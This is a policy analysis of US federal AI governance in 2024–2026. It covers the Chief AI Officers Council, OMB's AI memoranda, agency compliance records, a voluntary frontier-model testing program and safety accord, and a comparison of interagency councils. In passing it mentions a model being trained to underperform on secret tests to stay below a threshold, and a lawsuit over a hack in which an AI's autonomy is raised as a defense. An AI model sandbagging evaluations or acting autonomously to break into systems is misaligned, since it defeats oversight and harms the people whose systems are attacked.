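The Chief AI Officers (CAIO) Council, which OMB first convened in 2024, is made up of the officials in charge of AI at the large agencies and deals with the AI that agencies use themselves. Unlike the bank regulators' council, which can set binding standards for examinations, it cannot set binding standards. Agencies' binding duties in this field come from OMB.

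### The committees before it

The White House set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in May 2018. The director of the White House science office co-chairs it with an official from Commerce, Energy or the National Science Foundation, which rotate yearly. In January 2021, the science office gained a National AI Initiative Office under an act of Congress. That office supports the committee with staff on loan from agencies. According to GAO, the committee works mainly on research, such as which areas to prioritize, while the office is a contact point that promotes access to technology and good practice across agencies. Neither was responsible for checking how a benefits agency used AI on its claims.

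Presidents and Congress made the rules on AI, and agencies were slow to follow the early ones. A 2019 order led to a requirement that agencies with power to regulate AI publish plans for doing so. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that only five of 40 did. In 2020 Congress told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI, but OMB had not done so when GAO reported in December 2023. By then 20 agencies had listed their AI uses, but only five had given complete information about every use.

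### One council under two presidents

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI led to the council, and OMB issued detailed rules for agencies in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. Every agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The 24 large agencies also had to set up an internal AI governance board, and agencies had until late September to publish a compliance plan.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In April, Vought replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21, but he still told OMB to convene a chief AI officers' council by July 2. The new memorandum also kept the chief AI officers and the inventories of AI uses, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes.

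On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended formalizing the council as the "primary venue" for agencies to coordinate on adopting AI. The deadline for convening it had passed three weeks earlier, but the administration had not announced that the council had met again. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, searched on July 23 for information on the council's status, functions and members and found none. OMB did not answer the site's question.

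OMB soon confirmed that Barbaccia, then the Federal CIO, would also be the federal chief AI officer. MeriTalk expected him to lead the council and listed the tasks in the plan. The council was to start working with six other councils, including those for chief information officers and chief data officers. The plan assigned the tasks that needed money or authority to OMB, with GSA and the personnel office. These included a program to lend AI specialists between agencies, a shared set of purchasing tools, and a rule that employees who could benefit from advanced language models should have access to them.

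### What the council may do

Under Vought's memorandum, the council's two main duties are to coordinate agencies' development and use of AI, "including enabling compliance" with the memorandum, and to develop and promote shared templates, technical resources and good examples. The CAIO Council's *About CAIOC* repeats both almost word for word, though it widens the first to cover OMB's memoranda in general. It leaves out the duty to advance the principles for trustworthy AI in a 2020 executive order, the memorandum's exclusion of national security systems, and the council's end date.

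"Enabling" compliance means helping agencies that want to comply. The council has no duty to find out whether agencies have complied, and it cannot decide what compliance requires. Its formal role is even smaller than that of the CIO Council, which has a statutory duty to recommend policy to OMB. In practice the difference is probably small, because an OMB official chairs both councils and can ask members for advice at any meeting.

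The council is to end on April 3, 2030, five years after the memorandum's date, "unless otherwise authorized by the OMB Director". GAO's summary of the term as five years is correct but incomplete. GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* counts the five years from the council's creation, which would give a later date. The exception matters more than the date because it lets the OMB director extend the council. The CDO Council's authority, by contrast, expired because Congress did not act, and OMB had to issue a new memorandum to revive it.

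Congress requires OMB to update its AI guidance by April 2027 and every two years after that, so the council's founding text should come up for revision twice before 2030. The OMB director could change or abolish the council sooner.

### The duties that bind agencies

M-25-21 has a table of actions with deadlines, and OMB is responsible for convening the council. Nearly everything else falls on the agencies:

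| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | Every agency | June 2, 2025 |
| Set up an AI governance board | The 24 large agencies | July 2, 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | The 24 large agencies | September 30, 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan, or state that the agency uses no AI | Every agency | September 30, 2025, then every two years until 2036 |
| Write a policy on generative AI | Every agency | December 29, 2025 |
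| Apply minimum practices to high-impact AI, or stop using it | Every agency except the intelligence agencies | April 3, 2026 |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every agency except Defense and the intelligence agencies | Yearly |

Statutes also impose some of these duties. Congress required the inventories in 2022, before the AI council existed, and told OMB to consult the CIO Council and the CDO Council about them.

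The rule on high-impact AI is the most demanding. It probably covers the claims software from the earlier example, because M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it to detect fraud against government services. The benefits agency must test the software under realistic conditions before using it. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can run sample claims through it and study the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers costs, data quality and effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the software must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

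Once the software is running, the agency has to monitor it, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, people whose claims it flags should get a prompt human review and a chance to appeal. Users and the public need a way to send comments.

The agency has three ways to avoid some or all of this. An official can document that the software isn't high-impact because its output is not the "principal basis" for any decision. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Or the agency can run a small, temporary pilot, which the chief AI officer must certify.

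A waiver under M-25-21 works much like comply or explain. The chief AI officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence, and the agency must publish a summary. But the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it and does not need OMB's consent. Unlike Biden's encryption rule, M-25-21 has no step for escalating a weak explanation to more senior officials, and the council has no part in these decisions.

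Agencies can be stricter than OMB requires. The National Archives allows its chief AI officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

### Who sits on the council

Most chief AI officers have another job. Wang and colleagues searched the websites of 266 agencies for chief AI officers and found 80, as of October 2024. Of these, 89 percent already held another significant post, most commonly chief information officer, at 29 percent, followed by chief data officer, at 15 percent. Many members of the AI council can therefore also meet on the CIO Council or the CDO Council. In 1997 GAO worried that CIOs with several jobs would neglect information management, and the same concern applies to chief AI officers.

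The officers did not have much money either. About two-thirds of the agencies that Wang and colleagues examined had not specifically requested funds for AI in their fiscal 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, agencies that asked for money to run the chief AI officer's office requested $270,000 on average. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its much larger AI and data office. Uncertainty about the budget that year may explain some of the missing requests.

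The main study of the council's membership is *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, by Denford, Dawson and Desouza, which the Brookings Institution published in June 2026. The researchers took names from Leadership Connect, a commercial directory of officials, and career histories from LinkedIn and government websites. They found 17 members under Biden and nine under Trump. By their count, 89 percent of the Trump-era members had come from another government job, compared with 19 percent of the Biden-era members. They also found that the current group leans more toward security and running computer systems. They concluded that the Biden council was suited to generating ideas and the Trump council to applying AI inside government.

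The data can't support much of that. Vought gave seats to the chief AI officers of 24 agencies, so the Trump-era list of nine covers well under half of the council. That list also includes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who is not a chief AI officer, and Jonathan Mayer, who left the Justice Department's AI post in early 2025, according to GovCIO. Christopher Alvares has been the Agriculture Department's officer since 2023 but appears only on the Trump-era list. The Biden-era list is the only one to include Mangala Kuppa, who still holds the post at Labor.

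The researchers also coded careers inconsistently, recording Biden-era members' last job before joining the council but Trump-era members' current job. If the comparison used that coding, part of the gap comes from the coding itself, because everyone on the current council works for the government.

Denford and colleagues also cite growth in the money agencies had committed to AI contracts, from $355 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. This is good evidence that the government is adopting AI faster, but weak evidence about the council. The Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of the $91.8 billion the contracts could eventually be worth, and the council's remit excludes national security systems.

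A more basic problem is that many council seats may have no permanent occupant. GovCIO's roster of October 19, 2026, covers 21 of the 24 large agencies. GovCIO could not identify a chief AI officer at five of them (Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, and Social Security), and seven others had acting officers. Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had found a named officer at all 24. OMB may know more than the public, because agencies must notify it within 30 days of a vacancy.

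The council's chair was changing too. Government Executive's *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (2026) reported his departure in July, and Farmer was picked to succeed him. Some officers also had new titles, because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump gave the job of advising on the government's wider AI strategy to a separate task force under the director of national intelligence, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

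Turnover is a familiar weakness of chief-officers councils. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 chief AI officers who had left by October 2026 and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. That would fit a post that agencies usually add to someone's existing duties, although those who left may not be typical of those who stay.

### Plans were easier than practices

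All 24 large agencies published their first compliance plans under M-24-10, 19 by the deadline and the other five within weeks. This was a big improvement on the 2019 order, under which five of 40 agencies had published plans.

Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 said they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and only nine explained how they would put them into effect. Wang and colleagues worked from public documents, so they may have missed measures that agencies took but did not publish.

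The second round looked even more uniform. The 2025 plans from HHS, the health department, and OPM, the personnel office, have nearly identical headings, including one on ending the use of AI that breaks the rules, probably because OMB had promised agencies a template. But FedScoop found that agencies varied in how carefully they decided which uses were high-impact and in how closely they followed the risk practices.

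The deadline of April 3, 2026, was the first real test, because agencies then had to apply the practices or switch the AI off. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories:

| Agency | What FedScoop found in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
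| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use met every requirement |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Met some requirements for two uses, but gave no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Moved one system out of the high-impact category, and had not met all the requirements for another |
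| Energy | Moved both of its high-impact uses out of the category |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and did not reply |

The deadline clearly had some effect, because agencies updated their inventories around it and withdrew several uses. Moving a use back to development also exempts it from the practices, so Veterans Affairs could have moved its four out of either caution or convenience. Agencies also write their own inventories, so a completed testing field shows outsiders only that the agency wrote an answer, not whether the test was any good.

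Removing an AI use from the high-impact category can be a way to avoid requirements or a correction of an earlier mistake. The Department of Energy removed two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. A tool that helps staff draft documents is usually not the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so the new label may be right. But each agency decides alone, so the same assistant could be high-impact in one department and exempt in another.

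Missing information is more worrying at Homeland Security, where agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by comparing their photographs with a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its findings. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that OMB had first asked for similar practices in March 2024.

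Agencies rarely used formal waivers. Most inventories did not mention them, and FedScoop found one in use at Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver that it must justify to OMB if it can relabel a system or leave its inventory out of date without an evident penalty, though the low use could also mean that agencies found the practices manageable.

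### When nobody is available to check

Several of the practices need staff, and the government has fewer than it did. About a quarter of the AI-specific jobs that agencies had advertised were posted from 2024 onward, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Many of the people hired were therefore still on probation, and easier to dismiss, when the administration began cutting staff in early 2025. Agencies also lost experienced technologists in cuts that shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000.

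At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors to do it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that Rojas would give AI agents as few privileges as possible and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep humans involved and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child.

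Rojas was speaking as one official, and the Agriculture Department has not adopted that view as policy. The proposal conflicts with M-25-21 only in some cases, since OMB requires human oversight only for high-impact uses and lets agencies choose a suitable form. An agent that sorts network alerts could run with little supervision. An agency that used the same argument for software that denies benefits would need a waiver to comply.

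The council can do little about a staff shortage. It could spread a cheaper testing method, but OMB is responsible for the program to lend specialists between agencies.

### Did the council change anything?

The best case for the council rests on the 2024 compliance plans. Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between council members and agencies outside it. All 24 large agencies, which form the core of the council, published plans, 79 percent of them on time. Among 11 other large independent agencies, six published a plan or a statement that they used no AI, three of them on time.

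Part of that gap surely has other causes. The 24 agencies have bigger staffs, and OMB and GAO watch them more closely. The chair may also have invited some of the independent agencies to join. A council meeting might have helped an officer stuck on a section of the plan, but an OMB deadline would have produced most of the plans anyway.

The April 2026 results are harder to credit to the council. Veterans Affairs, which had 90 high-impact uses to document, and Justice, which had no public update, both have seats on it. If membership had much effect on compliance, members should have differed less.

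The council's central job is sharing. In April 2026, GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs. The four agencies did not regularly collect or share lessons from buying AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). Officials at each agency said that current policies gave them no reason to. All four agencies are large enough to have a seat on the council, and all four agreed to change their policies.

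This is the most damaging evidence against the council, though purchasing officials may have their own ways of exchanging advice, and OMB had assigned GSA to build a shared collection of AI purchasing information. Still, two years after OMB first convened the council, four of the government's biggest technology buyers had no routine for sharing what they had learned.

A month earlier, GAO had reported that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy problems that experts had identified in agencies' use of AI. It suggested that OMB could use the AI council or the Federal Privacy Council to help agencies share solutions.

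On this record, OMB's deadlines changed what agencies published and, in a few cases, which systems they ran. The council's own effect was probably small, though its members may have shaped OMB's memoranda in private, as with the CIO Council.

### Risk governance or faster adoption

Supporters of the council disagree about what it is for. One group thinks chief AI officers exist mainly to protect the public from bad uses of AI. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024), a report for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, calls for agencies to say publicly who their officers are, choose them against common criteria and give priority to civil rights. Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at several technology companies, told Axios that without tools, staff and authority such roles "can just be for show" (*A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs*,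 2024).

The best reason for this view is that people have no other government to apply to if, for example, their disability claim is wrongly flagged. A council with this purpose would compare how agencies classify and test similar systems and ask the outliers to explain their choices.

The Trump administration wants the council to speed up adoption. Vought told agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation" and to remove requirements that get in the way. Delay can hurt the public too. The high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and a hospital that waits a year for paperwork may miss cancers the software would have caught. A council focused on adoption would spend its time passing working tools between agencies, and M-25-21 already requires agencies to share most of their custom-built AI code.

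Denford and colleagues call the two approaches "governance-led adoption" and "adoption-led governance". The rules changed less than these labels suggest. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that Vought merged Biden's categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. He kept the rules on testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals. Anex-Ries took this continuity as a sign that both parties support such safeguards.

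A shared list of which widely used tools count as high-impact would also serve both purposes. Agencies could adopt exempt tools quickly, without arguing over their status, and watchdogs could immediately see which agencies had mislabeled a dangerous one. The council could draft the list under its existing duty to share templates, and OMB could make it binding.

The two purposes conflict when an agency has a promising tool and nobody free to review it. Under M-25-21, the agency's chief AI officer has much of the say over whether to wait and can waive the review. Vought made the same officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency and for overseeing compliance with the risk rules. Denford and colleagues expect the administration to judge these officers mainly on what they deploy, which would give them a reason to waive reviews and little reason to tell the council.

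## Coordinating oversight of AI developers in 2026

The Chief AI Officers Council has no authority over the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. President Trump set up two voluntary arrangements for those companies in 2026. Under an executive order he signed in June, developers can let security agencies test a model before its release. In October he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has since set dates for safety promises that six companies made in September.

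### A secret test and a 30-day window

The administration rethought its approach to AI after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*. Both models had advanced hacking abilities. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took part in meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

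On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the main job jointly to the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). They had 60 days to design a test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the chief of staff, the president's science adviser and NIST.

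A company that takes part first asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides using a classified benchmark, a set of tests with a secret threshold, after consulting officials such as the director of CISA. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners might include a power company that needs time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit.

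Trump gave the agencies a chance to examine the model but no new power to act on what they find. If testers discovered on day 20 that the model could break into hospital networks, they could warn the company and press it to delay the release, but the company could still go ahead on day 31.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. An agency therefore cannot cite the order as its reason for requiring a license, but this provision does not ban licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and Trump left agencies' existing legal powers intact.

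### What the testing program has produced

The agencies finished the AI framework by their August 1 deadline. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA said it wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

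By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the program, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticized the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. But the European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems by risk, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. The White House could also say how many models the NSA had tested without revealing anything about the tests.

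Even a list of participants would be weak evidence of influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. If those two companies joined the new framework, the government would mainly gain the NSA's classified test and a say in who gets the model early. Better evidence would be a company sharing its models for the first time, or delaying a release because of what the testers found, but the public record contains no example of either.

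The program also has little funding. Trump told agencies to pay for the order out of existing funds. The order's other projects include a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the fiscal 2027 budget. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which agencies must consult at nearly every step, has a few dozen staff and had recently lost some who worked on AI.

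### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies promised to set up internal controls on their models, give staff enough authority to oversee them, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the results.

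Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". But the four promises concern each company's own controls, auditor and board, so it is unclear how one company would learn that another had broken them.

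Some companies were already doing part of what they promised, or had previously committed to it. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Any audit that a company was already planning would be weak evidence of the accord's influence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence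 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The members are senior enough to commit their agencies, as on the Year 2000 council, which also reported to the president. But Koskinen worked on that problem full time, while Clayton also has to oversee the intelligence agencies.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. Trump also wants the Force to hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

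Its first visible product came on December 3, when the White House published deadlines for the accord, which had none. By December 31, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for its technical safety controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines came out of a meeting between the companies and the Force.

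This is modest evidence of influence. Two months after the accord, the companies accepted deadlines they had not accepted in September, and the Force is the most likely reason. But no deadline had passed by early December, and the companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

### What happens if a company refuses

Suppose one of the six companies has no auditor on January 1. The Force can criticize it in public, and Trump can call its chief executive. Trump and the companies announced no way of enforcing the accord, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A formal penalty would have to come from an agency using powers it already has:

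| Agency | Role in 2026 | What it could do under its own powers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Its chair is a vice chair of the Force | Take action against a company for unfair or deceptive practices |
| Defense Department | The NSA tests models, and Michael is a vice chair of the Force | Stop buying from a company, or exclude it as a supply chain risk |
| Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the Force | Exclude a company from the intelligence agencies, if the Federal Acquisition Security Council recommends it |
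| Homeland Security | Helps run the testing program through CISA | Order civilian agencies to secure their systems, or exclude a supplier on the same council's recommendation |
| Treasury | Helps run the testing program | Examine national banks' use of AI, through the Comptroller of the Currency |
| Personnel office | Its director is a vice chair of the Force | Decide which AI tools its own staff may use |

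Nearly all of these powers affect a developer only through its customers, and usually only when the customer is the government. The FTC is the main exception. It has treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could argue that a company that publicly promised an independent audit and skipped it had misled its customers. Such a case wouldn't settle how safe a model must be, and the FTC couldn't bring one against a company that never signed the accord.

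When Trump listed agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC. He put the FTC's chair on the Force five days later, so the omission may not mean much.

Developers also have reasons to stay out of the NSA's testing. The Congressional Research Service warned that participants might face probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract hackers.

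But refusing has risks too. Michael, who wrote the memorandum supporting Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts earlier in the year, is now helping to oversee an accord that Anthropic has signed. The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that step might affect companies' willingness to comply.

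Companies may therefore cooperate with a voluntary program because they fear what officials might do otherwise, which could make both arrangements stronger than their written terms suggest. But that fear is a poor substitute for a rule, because companies don't know in advance what would satisfy officials, and the public can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

A court could set a firmer limit. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the hack broke a state law on computer access and that OpenAI cannot use its AI's autonomy as a defense. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their models, whether or not they signed the accord.

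### Speed now or a standard later

The strongest argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The agencies produced a testing framework in 60 days, whereas EPA took nearly 11 years to issue its final rule on engineered microbes under the biotechnology framework. Congress offers no quicker route. Existing bills would require testing of some models before release, but Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".

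Cooperation may also give the government better information. Trump told reporters that frontier models are complex and that outsiders would find it hard to examine them. Developers know their models best, and they may be more open with testers who can't block a release.

Supporters also see the voluntary steps as groundwork for law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) makes a similar point about the June order. Bank regulators also agreed on common ratings before a law required them to cooperate, but bills were already before Congress. AI developers face a divided Congress and a president who opposes federal AI legislation, so they have less reason to agree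 on a demanding standard among themselves.

The main objection is that the companies have not agreed on an enforceable standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could then audit them, or a company could have an auditor examine only the parts it expected to pass. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound. FedRAMP accredited assessors before cloud companies could hire them, and no one accredits the accord's auditors.

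The testing program has a different weakness, because the NSA director helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centers under government contract assess the models and that agencies make the final decision, as in FedRAMP. There are currently no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the paper proposes that NIST publish them.

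Publishing criteria would take little effort and would help explain why one bank gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't. Outside assessors would be harder to fit in, because the window is at most 30 days and FedRAMP's fastest authorizations under the old board took about four months. The centers already have secure facilities and staff, so they could probably work faster than that. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose judgment they would be checking, than of the developers.

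Neither proposal would help with a developer that chooses not to participate. The Congressional Research Service listed this among the order's gaps, along with criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

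The Force could recommend any of these in its report. It will have little evidence of how well the voluntary approach works, because the report is due one day after the accord's last deadline and the companies can meet every deadline without completing an audit.

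## Which design features go with influence

The Super Intelligence Force has senior members and direct access to the president, but Congress has given it no powers of its own. The eight older councils offer some evidence on how much that matters. The table compares their main design features and what happened to the conduct of agencies or firms.

| | CIO Council | Year 2000 council | CDO Council | FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board | National security systems committee | Supply chain council | Biotechnology committee | Bank examination council |
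|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, then statute | Executive order | Statute, then OMB memo | OMB memo | Presidential directives | Statute | White House charter | Statute |
| Strongest power | Recommends policy to OMB | Oversees agencies, reports to president | Sets best practices agencies may decline | Approves cloud services | Issues rules agencies must follow | Recommends bans on suppliers | Members' promise to follow its advice | Sets binding examination standards |
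| Chair | OMB official | Full-time White House aide | Agency data officer | Three CIOs decided jointly | Defense official until 2026 | OMB official | Official of a member agency | Rotates among members |
| Rank of members | Agency CIOs | Officials able to commit resources | Agency data officers | Department CIOs | Officials of 21 bodies, now four | Officials of seven agencies | Senior agency officials | Mostly agency heads |
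| Staff and money | GSA support | Small staff, but $3.35 billion for agencies | GSA support | GSA program office | NSA staff | Unclear | Unclear | 15 staff in 2002, paid for by members |
| Published measurement | Congress's scorecard, from 2015 | OMB's quarterly rankings | None | List of approved services | None | One public order | None | None |
| Deadline | None | January 1, 2000 | OMB's, September 2026 | OMB's, June 2014 | For encryption, from 2022 | None | None | For written replies only |
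| Lead agency | OMB | OMB and industry regulators | OMB and GSA | GSA | NSA | Homeland Security, Defense or intelligence director | EPA, FDA or Agriculture | Each bank's regulator |
| Did conduct change? | Little traceable to it | Yes, but OMB's pressure came first | One data format, once OMB required it | Yes for vendors, partly for agencies | Mostly secret | One supplier excluded | Common definition, but a delayed rule | Yes for reports and ratings, no for methods |

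### What eight cases can show

The table has as many design features as councils, so almost any pattern in it could be a coincidence. The features also tend to occur together. The Year 2000 council had a senior chair, a fixed deadline, published rankings and emergency money for agencies, and nobody knows how it would have done with only two of them. The cases are not independent either, since OMB was involved in most of them.

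The eight councils are also a small and unusual sample. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Interagency Coordinative Mechanisms* put the number of interagency bodies in the hundreds. The eight left good records, often because Congress had sent auditors to examine a problem, so they may make councils look worse than they usually are. Research on collaboration can have the opposite bias. In 2014 GAO studied four interagency groups that its earlier reports had described as successful in some respect. It found that they held early meetings in person and looked for shared interests, but unsuccessful groups may have done the same.

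The councils' problems also differed in difficulty, so a well-designed council with a hard problem may look worse than a poorly designed one with an easy problem.

Even so, a single counterexample can show that a design feature isn't necessary for influence. If one council without a statute changed what agencies did, then councils can have influence without one, however many successful councils had a statute.

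### Statute, access or budget

In 1998 the CIO Council and the Year 2000 council both operated under executive orders, and both worked on the Year 2000 computer problem in the same agencies. But the Year 2000 council had a full-time chair who reported to the president, and its members could commit their agencies' resources. Repairs sped up after it started work. Other pressures explain part of that, but statutory authority doesn't, because neither council had it.

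In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) examine the tools that agencies with overlapping powers use to work together, from required consultation to joint rules, and judge how each affects cost, the quality of decisions and accountability. They argue that White House advisers can bring agencies into line without statutory authority, because people believe the advisers are close to the president and because the advisers can offer informal rewards, such as time with the chief of staff. Freeman held such a job in 2009 and 2010, which gave her direct knowledge of the role and perhaps a favorable view of it.

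The Congressional Research Service made a similar point in 2011 and added that such officials gain the most power in a crisis. Its example was the director of the Office of Homeland Security, a post President Bush created by executive order after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

The biotechnology committee's history fits this explanation worst. When the White House gave the committee's policy work to a council chaired by the vice president, EPA still could not get its rule approved. Being close to the president can help an official stop an agency from acting as well as get it to act.

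Budget pressure explains the councils' influence better than access does. OMB was already threatening agencies' technology money before President Clinton created the Year 2000 council, and the chair's visits to the slowest departments had no visible extra effect. FedRAMP is an exception, because OMB had the same budget powers but one of its lawyers denied that OMB could enforce its cloud rules. Having an OMB official as chair is a poor guide to influence, since the CIO Council has always had one. A council's influence depends on whether OMB is willing to use the budget to back the council's standard.

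A statute seems to matter most when a council wants to influence private firms, which the government usually can't command without one. The FedRAMP board is a partial exception. Cloud companies changed their products years before Congress passed a FedRAMP law, but they did so to sell to agencies.

A statute should also help a council survive, but the national security systems committee and the CDO Council have both carried on without one.

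Councils may even face a trade-off between having a statute and having access to the president. Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that when Congress writes coordination into law, it can blur who in the executive branch is accountable and insulate agencies from the president, unless the president takes part. The bank regulators are an example of this risk. Their council has a strong statute, but nobody could overrule the FDIC when it rejected a common definition of capital.

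### Rank, money and deadlines

The two councils that most clearly changed what agencies did, one on Year 2000 repairs and the other on bank examinations, both had members with the authority to commit their agencies. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) also advises agencies to send people who can make decisions on their behalf. The biotechnology committee fits this pattern least well, because its members were also senior enough to carry out an agreement but could not agree on what to recommend.

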